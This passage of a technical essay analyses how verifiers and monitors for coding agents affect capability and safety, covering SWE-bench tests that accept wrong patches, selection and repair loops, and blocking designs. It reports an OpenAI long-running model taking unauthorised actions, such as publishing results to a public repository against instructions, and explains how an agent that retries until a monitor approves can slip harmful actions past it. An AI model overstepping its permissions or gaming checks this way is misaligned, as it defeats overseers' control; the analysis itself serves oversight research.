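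Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7% on 682 tasks from SABER, compared with the same agent without a monitor. SABER is a benchmark of development requests that could lead to harm, such as lost data or a leaked password. Safe completions also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, while the agent more often declined the task or paused to ask the user. Claude Code's auto mode reached 44.0% safe completions with the same underlying model, but its agent software was different, so 57.4% is not an exact baseline for it. A system that runs in that software and never blocks commands reached 54.1%. These benchmark tasks all involve some danger, so the loss in everyday programming is probably much smaller.

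Another benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. The agent safely completed 17.6% of them without a monitor and 60.8% with Caper. In a similar case, a user asked for a database migration, but the project's migration command also deleted three tables. The summary showed that the database had shrunk, so the model blocked the command and the system restored the database. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

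The agent in that example finished the job because a monitor stopped its first attempt. A migration that deletes three tables is a failure, just as a SWE-bench patch fails if it breaks something that used to work. If harm counts as failure, a monitor can raise the solve rate by preventing harm. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper with bare refusals, so the gain may come mostly from undoing the damage and giving the agent another chance.

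### Longer runs and more pull requests

An agent that makes fewer approval requests can work longer without a person. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, a task of 500 actions would need about 36 manual approvals. With Auto-review, about one such task in seven would stop, assuming stops occur at random. Manual approval also requires someone to be present. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode and reviews their finished work in the morning.

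The system completes more tasks in a day, and people can give it tasks that would take too long to supervise, but the generator doesn't get better at programming. Benchmark scores usually don't reflect these gains, because most coding benchmarks let the agent run commands without waiting for a person.

The size of the gain depends on whether users were waiting for approvals before. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. For these users, auto mode adds a protective check and some interruptions but saves no waiting time. At Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode partly to keep engineers from bypassing the checks, about 10% of sessions include a denial.

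Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR (pull request) is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project. The figure is weak evidence that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic sells the product, and it doesn't give the comparison period or describe the comparison group in its article. Developers who already delegate a lot of work to agents also have more reason to switch on auto mode, and they might have produced more pull requests anyway.

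A count of pull requests doesn't measure quality either. The additional ones could be smaller than usual or contain mistakes that someone has to fix later. They also take time to review, so a developer who submits more may be shifting work to colleagues. Useful output probably increases somewhat, because people who no longer wait for approvals can spend the time on something else, but 25% is not a reliable estimate of the increase. A company could get a better estimate by randomly assigning developers to auto mode or manual approval, then comparing how many of each group's changes remain in the code after several months.

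### Deployments that depend on monitoring

A monitor can also make a company willing to deploy an agent that it would otherwise hold back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. The company had given some employees access to a model designed to work unattended for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI paused access after the model took actions that its users had not authorised. In one case, it submitted its results to a public code repository after being told to post them only on Slack.

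Before restoring internal access, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited internal access in July 2026 or shortly before, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

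While access was paused, the model did no work for those employees. When access returned, they could again give it long, difficult problems. On those problems, restoring access makes a bigger difference than any gain from selection or repair, because without it the employees couldn't use the system at all.

Monitoring was only one of four changes. OpenAI also wrote new evaluations based on the failures, gave users a better view of what the agent was doing, and trained the model further. The training improved, among other things, the model's memory for instructions during long runs. The account doesn't establish whether OpenAI would have restored access without the monitor, or with the monitor alone. And since the model's weights had changed by the time access was restored, the case doesn't isolate the effect of a verifier used only at deployment.

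Auto-review had a similar role on a smaller scale. Trębacz and colleagues write that it made OpenAI more confident in running long tasks without a person watching. By April 2026, it accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens. They also warn that it doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't be used to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. If the people in charge trust a monitor, even too much, it can make a deployment acceptable to them.

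### Comments on finished code

OpenAI's code reviewer comments on finished changes but doesn't block them. The author decides whether to act on the comments, often with help from Codex, so the process is a repair loop in which a person approves each repair.

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. If each Codex pull request that received comments had received only one, the comments would have led to changes in about 17% of all the Codex pull requests.

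A change doesn't prove that the comment identified a bug, because the author may have just preferred a different style. Even if it did, a colleague or a test might have found the same bug later. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers. The reviewer probably improves the code that OpenAI's developers and agents produce together, but nobody has published how much.

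The reviewer's designers chose to miss some problems in order to raise fewer false alarms. They wanted comments with a high expected value:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

A comment is worth making if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it is correct, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the damage from a false alarm, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a correct comment saves two hours, checking any comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 22% chance of being correct. A team building a productivity tool could use the same rule.

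Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. In tests on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that deployment could also provide extra training signals. If the reviewer's verdicts were used to train Codex, the reviewer would no longer be used only for monitoring.

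Some developers have begun to treat a clean review as proof that their code is safe to deploy. Trębacz called this a risk because a clean review doesn't guarantee safety. If it leads people to check their code less carefully, they may miss bugs they would otherwise have caught, and the gain in finished work will look larger than it is.

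## How much of the gain is code that only passes the tests?

Selection and repair both search for code that passes a check, so part of their gain may come from wrong code that passes. Researchers in automatic program repair had the same problem before language models. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) recounts that they called a patch "plausible" if it passed every test but was still wrong.

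On SWE-bench Verified, roughly 15% to 20% of the patches that count as solved fail stricter tests. A large gain from selection would probably shrink under such tests but not disappear, while a gain of one or two points could consist entirely of wrong code.

### The verifier and the hidden tests

In most of the SWE-bench experiments described above, the verifier chose a patch without access to the hidden tests that scored it. A patch that exploited only the verifier's weaknesses would therefore fail those tests and lower the score. The hidden tests don't protect against mistakes that both they and the verifier miss.

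Suppose that 40% of attempts at a task are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the hidden tests, and 50% fail them. Two verifiers each accept 90% of the correct attempts. One of them also rejects 90% of wrong attempts of either kind. The other shares the hidden tests' blind spot, so it rejects 90% of the attempts that fail those tests but only 10% of the wrong ones that pass. With many attempts and a random choice among the accepted ones, the results are:

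| System | Benchmark score | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 50% | 40% |
| Verifier with independent errors | 88% | 86% |
| Verifier with the same blind spot | 90% | 72% |

The verifier with independent errors produces a real gain of 46 points, but the benchmark score rises by 38. The other verifier produces a real gain of 32 points, but the score rises by 40, so the benchmark ranks the worse verifier higher.

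If the same tests serve as both verifier and benchmark, the score can't show how much of the gain is code that only passes the tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the gaps they found between weak and strong models if they had scored the programs with the same tests used to select them.

Tests written from the same bug report tend to check the case that the report describes, so they can easily miss the same errors. A critic trained on unit-test results, like the one OpenHands built in 2025, can have the same blind spots because it learns to predict which patches pass such tests, whether or not the patches are correct.

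### Stronger generators fool fixed tests more often

A test suite's false acceptance rate depends on which wrong programs the generator writes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier and HumanEval+ to judge correctness. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Models with higher solve rates generally had higher false acceptance rates. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP.

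This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, so almost any test catches them, while a strong model's tend to fail only on unusual inputs.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 88% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 4% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place.

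When a verifier returns a score, the choice of threshold may explain why it accepts a larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama 3.1 model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 still favored the large model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. This adjustment can't be made for a test suite, which has no threshold.

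That experiment covered only two generators and no code, so its results may not apply to critics that score patches. Either way, a developer who replaces the generator should measure the verifier's error rates again.

### Wrong patches that SWE-bench accepts

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong patches among those that SWE-bench had counted as solved. GPT-4o wrote extra tests for each task. When an agent's patch and the original human fix behaved differently on these tests, two of the researchers checked whether the benchmark's own tests had been too weak. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn had to handle missing data. The benchmark's test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so it accepted a patch that raised an error when only one did.

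The study found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passing, 176 in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests were only part of the cause. In SWE-bench Verified, new tests exposed 92 wrong patches, and corrections to the software that reads the test logs exposed 79, with a small overlap.

The tests from *UTBoost* found weaknesses in only 36 tasks, but a more aggressive search found many more. In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, a model wrote tests for code near the fix that existing tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The final suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, while *UTBoost*'s tests had rejected 105 of the same patches. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average,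 and the top agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and into fifth place.

How many of these patches are wrong depends on how strictly one defines a correct patch. In one task, agents had to write code that supplies a database password to a PostgreSQL program. The benchmark tested only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without converting other types to text. The new tests reject those patches, which would still work for anyone whose password is text.

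The model also saw the human fix when it wrote the tests, so its tests could require details that the bug report never mentioned. The researchers found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. Without those tasks, the suites reject 15.2% of passing patches, and the average score falls by 11.2 points. A less aggressive study, which *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* cites, put the average overstatement at 6.2 points. However, *SWE-ABS* examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, so most rejections do seem to reflect real faults.

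### Correct patches that SWE-bench rejects

Benchmark tests also reject some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not have, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't request.

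The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that couldn't guess the missing details would score at most about 84%. Faults like these make the benchmark understate the gain from selection, because choosing a correct patch doesn't raise the score if the hidden tests reject it.

Some models pass such tests because they saw the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name, remembered from the software's later release notes. Such memorization mainly inflates scores both with and without selection. It inflates the gain from selection only when some attempts recall the missing detail and others don't.

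The audit can't show that false acceptance is rare, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often fail, and wrong patches that pass are more common on tasks that models seem to solve. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to investigating agents, and 9.4% according to human engineers. The method from *SWE-ABS* lowered scores on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks don't guarantee better tests.

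### Would maintainers merge the code?

Maintainers may reject a patch that works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the hidden tests.

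The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the 47. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the maintainers required more than correctness. The agents also couldn't revise their patches after a review, as human contributors normally can. METR concludes that benchmark scores can mislead people about how useful agents are, but doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code.

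None of this work measured selection directly. A verifier that only runs tests can't distinguish a mergeable patch from an unmergeable one if both pass. Rejecting wrong programs may still favour better code to some extent, because correctness and good style are correlated. When Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on naming, comments and line length, wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests followed these rules less closely than correct ones did.

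### How far can selection push the output?

A system may game the verifier by submitting programs that the verifier overrates. Choosing the best of n attempts can change what the system submits only by a limited amount, whatever the verifier. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Here it is the average, over submitted programs, of the logarithm of each program's probability with selection divided by its probability without selection. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

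Let u be the share of attempts that score below a particular program. The program wins if the other n − 1 attempts all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n attempts. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by

n × uⁿ⁻¹.

For the winning attempt, the average of log u is −1/n. The average logarithm of the multiplier, which is the divergence, is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n.

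This comes to about 0.8 nats for five attempts and 1.8 for 16. Ties between scores can only reduce it, so the formula gives the maximum for any verifier.

The multiplier never exceeds n, the number of attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the verifier, a system that makes 16 attempts will submit the trick at most 16 times in 10,000. Selection alone can therefore make a trick common among submissions only if the generator already produces it fairly often. Training on the same verdicts has no such limit, because each update can make the trick more common in the next round of attempts.

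But a small divergence can do a lot of harm. If 10% of attempts contain a mistake that the verifier scores above every correct answer, a system that makes 16 attempts will submit that mistake 81% of the time. The bound limits how far the output moves, whether towards correct programs or wrong ones.

The bound also applies to a single choice among finished attempts. An agent that chooses the best of five actions at each of 40 steps makes 40 choices, so its limit is about 32 nats. The formula gives no limit for a repair loop, because feedback changes the generator's input and therefore the programs it is likely to write.

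Repair can fit a program to bad tests even when few of the original attempts would have passed them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports 220 cases in which a patch failed model-generated tests. Repair produced 22 patches that passed those tests, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers withheld the generated tests and returned only a pass or fail result, fewer patches passed the generated tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too.

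### What does approval mean after selection?

Once a system has used a verifier to choose a patch, a developer can't use the same verifier to check it. In the worked example with a 30% solve rate, the verifier catches nine out of ten wrong patches if a developer runs it on a single patch. If the system instead makes five attempts and submits one that the verifier accepted, the developer receives a correct patch on 69% of tasks and a wrong one on 18%. The verifier has already accepted all of these patches, so running it again can't separate the wrong ones from the correct ones.

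The approval is still informative, since about 79% of submitted patches are correct, compared with 30% of all attempts. But the 79% already reflects selection by that approval, so the developer can't count the approval again as independent evidence that a patch is safe.

This matters for monitors because people use their alarms to learn how an agent behaves. If an agent keeps proposing actions until the monitor accepts one, every harmful action that runs is one the monitor missed. A log of completed actions would contain no alarms, whether the agent was careful or the monitor couldn't detect some kinds of harmful action. If the log also includes rejected proposals, a rise in rejections can show that the agent is trying more harmful actions, but not how many got through.

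Selection makes the verifier less informative only about attempts that have gone through selection. The verifier remains just as informative about a fresh attempt, because selection doesn't change the generator. If developers trained the generator on the verifier's verdicts, its fresh attempts could also be fitted to the verifier.

### Checking with a held-out verifier

A developer can check submitted patches with a held-out verifier, one that played no part in choosing them. In the worked example, if the held-out verifier has the same error rates as the selecting verifier and makes its mistakes independently, 97% of the patches it also approves are correct, up from 79% without this check. But if it accepts 60% of the wrong patches that the selecting verifier approved, only 85% are correct.

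Verifiers often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made mistakes independently, only about 15% would have.

Agent-written tests are an obvious candidate for a held-out code verifier. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) ran such tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches, the highest rate of any configuration, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

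GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch on 47.7% of tasks. On the others, at least one wrong patch, out of an average of 89 per task, passed or gave no clear result. The tests reproduced the bug, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every correct one on only 9.2% of tasks, which was the best result. Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so a patch with a mistake those tests miss still counts as correct, although they removed tasks whose tests looked weak.

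Sometimes two verifiers disagree and nobody can tell which is right. In one task, about a setting in the web server Caddy that lists network addresses, only the official tests check the order of the addresses, and only the agent's tests require an error when the list is empty. The bug report specifies neither behaviour. A held-out verifier can flag patches in such cases, but a person has to decide what the software should do.

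A held-out verifier also stays independent only if its rejections don't trigger more attempts. If the system retries until both verifiers accept a patch, both have helped select it, and neither can detect its remaining errors. One way to avoid this is to run the held-out verifier on a random sample of submitted patches and use the results only to estimate the error rate.

### How much of the gain survives?

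None of these studies applied stricter tests to the same pool of patches before and after selection, so the gain in correct patches can only be estimated. In the CodeMonkeys experiment, selection raised the score from 45.8% to 57.4%, a gain of 11.6 points. If 20% of passing patches are wrong both before and after selection, the share of tasks with a correct patch rises from 36.6% to 45.9%, a gain of 9.3 points.

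Selection could also favour wrong patches that pass the tests, in which case less of the gain would remain after excluding them. To eliminate the CodeMonkeys gain, selection would have to raise the share of wrong patches among the passing ones from 20% to 36%. That large an increase is possible if the verifier and the hidden tests miss mostly the same errors. A much smaller increase would eliminate a smaller gain. The *LLM-as-a-Verifier* method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 76.1% to 78.2%, and an increase in the wrong share from 20% to 22% would cancel that improvement.

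Results on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, also suggest that large gains are mostly real. Iyengar selected programs with the public example tests and scored them with the full test suites. The success rate rose from 2.9% with a budget of four samples from a small model to 15.3% with a budget of 256. Larger budgets also allowed the use of a larger model, so selection doesn't account for the whole increase. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, so these tests are better verifiers than many tests in everyday projects.

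If selection neither improves nor worsens code style, about half of the absolute CodeMonkeys gain would remain by the maintainers' standard. The proportional gain is still about 25% more solved tasks in each of these estimates, because they assume the same share of bad patches with and without selection, which lowers both scores by the same factor. The strengthened SWE-bench tests and records of many agents' attempts are public, so researchers could measure the gain instead of estimating it by scoring selected and randomly chosen patches from the same pool.

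## Can a verifier be deployed without raising capability?

Using a verifier to select or repair code probably still raises the solve rate when wrong code that passes the tests is excluded. A developer who wants oversight without extra capability therefore has to control what happens after a verdict. If nobody makes another attempt because of the verdict, the verifier leaves capability unchanged or lowers it. This is hard to arrange, because a user who receives no code can run the tool again. A verifier that checks authorisation or security is more likely to be neutral, since its verdicts need not favour programs that solve the task. Like a verifier of correctness, it can still raise capability later if developers train a model on the code it accepted.

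### Five designs on one task

The table compares five uses of the verdict, with at most three attempts. It uses the generator and verifier from the earlier worked example, in which 30% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. In the row with reasons, a reason raises the next attempt's chance of being correct to an assumed 45%. The ranking system submits an accepted attempt if there is one and otherwise picks any of the three.

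| Design | Correct program delivered | Wrong program delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the verdict | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Block and stop | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| Block, with silent retries | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| Block, with reasons and retries | 68% | 13% | 19% |
| Rank three attempts | 58% | 42% | 0% |

A system that only records the verifier's verdicts doesn't raise coding capability as long as nobody uses the log to redo the task, because the program reaches the user unchanged and the generator receives nothing from the verifier. Auditors get a log of everything the agent did, undistorted by selection. However, any harmful command has already run by the time someone reads the log.

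If the system blocks each program the verifier rejects and doesn't try again, it removes most of the wrong programs and a tenth of the correct ones. The user learns that the attempt failed, and the generator again receives nothing from the verifier.

Silent retries nearly double the unaided solve rate, even though the generator receives no information about whether or why its program failed. The user sees only the program that passes the verifier, and auditors have no record of the rejected attempts unless the system stores them.

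Returning a reason helps the generator most, and it also reveals what the verifier checks. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and Treude (2025) gave GPT-4o reports from two static analysers, which inspect code without running it. Within ten rounds, security issues fell from more than 40% to 13%. Such figures can mislead when the same analyser supplies the reasons and measures the result. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) made 12 comparisons on a benchmark whose tasks tend to trigger alerts. Feedback significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12, but a separate security check confirmed a significant gain in only two.

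Ranking delivers about as many correct programs as silent retries but almost three times as many wrong ones, because the system submits something even when the verifier has rejected every attempt. A developer who replaces blocking with ranking keeps the capability gain but loses most of the protection.

### Blocking without a retry

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured how blocking affects an agent that repairs bugs in Google's code. The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs reported by people, and 11% of the attempts fixed the bug. To judge a patch, a model wrote a description of a proper fix from the bug report and the original code. It then compared the patch with that description and returned a verdict, from which the system derived a confidence score.

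Among patches that passed the existing build and tests, 14% fixed the bug. When the system showed developers only patches with scores in the top tenth, the figure rose to 29%. But filtering substantially reduced the share of bugs for which developers saw a working patch. That share was about 11% without a filter, and it fell by two, four and seven percentage points as the filter became stricter.

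The verifier's input also mattered. A version that judged the agent's whole run without the description of a proper fix accepted 64% of the failing patches, while the version that used the description accepted 28%.

Another filter ran before the agent started. It used only the bug report to predict whether the agent would succeed, and kept 39 of the 174 bugs. Adding the strictest patch filter left 12 bugs, and 53% of the patches shown for them worked.

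Whether a company then fixes fewer bugs depends on what limits the number it can fix. Suppose its reviewers have time for 100 patches a week and there are far more bugs than that. If 14% of the patches they review work, they approve 14 working patches a week, and if 29% work, they approve 29. In the second case, the agent solves a smaller share of the bugs it attempts, but the company fixes about twice as many, provided it can afford to run the agent on many more bugs.

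Better patches may also lead more developers to use the tool. Cambronero and colleagues argue that bad patches erode developers' trust, which affects whether they adopt a tool. A team might switch off an agent that is wrong six times out of seven but keep one that is right half the time. The filter would then give that team some fixes instead of none. The study measured patch quality rather than adoption, so the size of this effect is unknown.

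### The user as the retry loop

In the worked example, blocking and stopping leaves the user with no program two times out of three. Many users will then run the tool again. A user who makes up to three attempts, stopping at the first accepted program, has a 57% chance of getting a correct one, the same as if the developer had built in two silent retries. The developer would still record a success rate of 27% per session.

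The verifier's share of that gain depends on how well the user could have checked the programs without it. Someone who can't judge code would have taken the first program, which is right 30% of the time, so the verifier adds 27 points. Someone with a perfect set of tests would have reached 66% in three attempts without the verifier, and adding it lowers that to 61% because it withholds some correct programs. This user does have less testing to do, since only about a third of the programs get through.

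People can also choose among patches better than a filter can. Cambronero and colleagues examined patches for 50 bugs found by tools that detect memory errors and similar faults. A single patch that passed the bug's test was acceptable 50% of the time. Among four such patches, at least one was acceptable 74% of the time, and stricter filtering lowered that figure. A developer willing to read four patches would therefore do better with the looser filter.

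Many users write a follow-up message instead of starting a new session. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) describes simple, vague feedback as far more common than carefully designed prompts, and cites evidence that models can perform much worse over several turns than on a single request. A message such as "try again" may therefore help less than a new session. This fits the earlier finding that restarting a model can work better than further debugging. However, a user who pastes the verifier's reason into the chat is running a repair loop manually.

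### Caps, delays and withheld reasons

A developer can limit the number of attempts, but even a low cap leaves most of the capability gain in place. In the example, the unaided solve rate is 30%. With a cap of two attempts it rises to 45%, and with a cap of three the gain is just over half of the largest possible. The solve rate stays at 30% only if the cap is one attempt.

Making the verifier worse can cancel the gain. With two attempts, a verifier that accepted 57% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones would leave the solve rate at 30%. But these acceptance rates cancel the gain only for a generator that starts at 30%, and a third attempt would raise the solve rate above that.

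Caps are also hard to enforce, because the system has to detect when two requests concern the same task, and a user can reword the request or open a new session. A limit on each account would be harder to avoid, but it would also stop people who have a lot of work. The denial limits in Claude Code and Codex don't solve this, since they return control to the user, who can start the agent again.

Limiting an agent's attempts helps more when the verifier checks authorisation. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. If an agent kept proposing such actions and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 17% after one attempt and 43% after three. But with a limit, a mistaken block can also end legitimate work.

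A company could keep users from reacting to verdicts immediately by delaying them, for example until a week after the work was finished. Urgent tasks would then gain nothing from the verifier, although users could still repair less urgent code. In the meantime, faulty programs would be in use and harmful commands would have run. If the system instead held each action until its verdict arrived, the agent would spend most of its time waiting.

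Withholding reasons stops the generator from using the verifier's diagnosis, but the generator can still gain from resampling. It may not remove much of the gain from repair either, since GPT-4 got most of its gain on MBPP from rejections without explanations. Withholding reasons also makes mistakes harder to correct. The customer-service agents recovered from fewer refusals when the monitor gave no reasons, and a person who doesn't know why a monitor refused an action can't easily argue that the refusal was wrong.

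The most effective restriction is to show verdicts only to people who don't use the agent's output, such as an audit team. Neither the generator nor the user can then act on the verdicts, so the solve rate doesn't change. But users continue to rely on programs that the auditors know are faulty. If the auditors step in to prevent harm, the user learns that something was rejected and can try again. Restricted access is therefore better for studying how an agent behaves than for protecting individual users.

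### Verifiers of authorisation and security

A test suite raises the solve rate because it accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones. A monitor that checks whether an action is allowed may accept both at the same rate. Suppose it accepts 90% of attempts whether or not they solve the task, so that t and f are both 90%. With one attempt, the solve rate in the example falls from 30% to 27%. Retries bring it back towards 30% but no higher, because accepted attempts are no more likely to be correct than rejected ones. When retries are allowed, a blocking verifier can come no closer than this to leaving the solve rate unchanged.

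Real monitors can lower the solve rate by forbidding something the task requires, or raise it by blocking a dangerous action that would also have ruined the work. Caper, for example, lowered safe completions on one benchmark and raised them on another.

Functionally correct code can still be insecure. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the functionally correct programs written by four open models failed a benchmark's security tests. A verifier that ran only functional tests would have accepted these insecure programs. Giving the models information about relevant weaknesses made their programs more secure on average but less often correct.

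Lunghi and colleagues measured this trade-off in models that received feedback from a security verifier. After each new line, the software around the model ran Semgrep, which checks code for known risky patterns. When Semgrep raised an alert, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested.

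| Benchmark | Works, no verifier | Works, with verifier | Works and is secure, no verifier | Works and is secure, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 96.3% | 82.2% | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| BaxBench | 65.9% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 28.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | 82.6% | 81.7% | 31.4% | 34.8% |

On RiskyPy, whose tasks tend to trigger alerts, whether the verifier raises capability depends on how success is defined. It lowers the share of programs that work by 14 points but raises the share that are both working and secure by 12. Part of that 12-point gain is possible without a verifier. When the model criticised and revised its own code, it reached 63.5%, although it used about 18 times as many output tokens as the plain model, compared with 1.7 times for the Semgrep method.

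The loss on BaxBench, a set of web server tasks, came mostly from one Semgrep rule. The task required each server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags that setting as a risk. Across the tests, models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. This made the servers unreachable, so they didn't work, but attacks failed too, and counting only successful attacks would have shown an improvement.

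On SecEvalPlus, the verifier changed little because it seldom raised an alert. Semgrep and a second analyser flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. The small gain in programs that were both working and secure was not statistically significant. Two older and weaker Qwen models did not improve significantly on any benchmark, and on RiskyPy the feedback broke more of their programs than it made safe.

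Many alerts were also mistaken. Among DeepSeek's working programs on RiskyPy, 47.6% of the flagged ones were insecure, compared with only slightly fewer, 45.5%, of all working programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep with human judgments of 1,080 programs. Semgrep matched the human judgment on only 65% of the programs, although it classified 60% as secure and people judged 61% secure. CodeQL, another widely used analyser, matched the human judgment on 61%.

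Human judgments of security are uncertain too. The RiskyPy results rely on a language model as judge, which Lunghi and colleagues compared with two experts on 50 programs. The experts agreed with each other on only 33 programs (66%), while the model agreed with each expert on about 73%. The evidence for the loss of working programs is stronger on BaxBench, where the researchers ran functional tests against each server.

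### From accepted code back to training

None of the designs above changes the generator's weights, but all of them can produce a log of accepted programs. Developers can fine-tune a model on this log, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the worked example, 79% of accepted programs are correct, so a generator that imitated them perfectly would solve the task 79% of the time in one attempt, without the verifier. Selection at deployment needs ten attempts to get close to that rate, which is its precision ceiling.

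Since 21% of the accepted programs are wrong, the training data would also contain mislabelled examples, which Stroebl and colleagues warn limit what a model can gain from this kind of training. If the verifier is a fixed test suite, a second round on the same task adds nothing, because everything the new generator writes already passes. The tests could not catch the remaining errors, even in a fresh attempt.

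Fine-tuning on accepted outputs is a form of reinforcement learning, even if nobody defines a reward. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, each attempt y at a task x changes the weights in the direction

R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and ∇ gives the change in weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. If accepted attempts have a reward of one and rejected attempts zero, the rejected ones drop out. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted attempts. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove this equivalence and extend it to data from earlier versions of a model. A company that only "curates" its logs with a verifier is therefore using the verdicts as a training signal.

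One experiment simulated five rounds of deployment and retraining with a small model on planning puzzles. An exact checker kept the valid solutions, and each new version of the model was trained on the valid solutions from all earlier versions. The number of solved tasks rose by 196% in two domains and 401% in a third. Testing the model on the same tasks that supplied its training data probably increased the gain. The experiment also used planning puzzles rather than code. But later versions found much longer plans, so they had learned more than how to format an answer.

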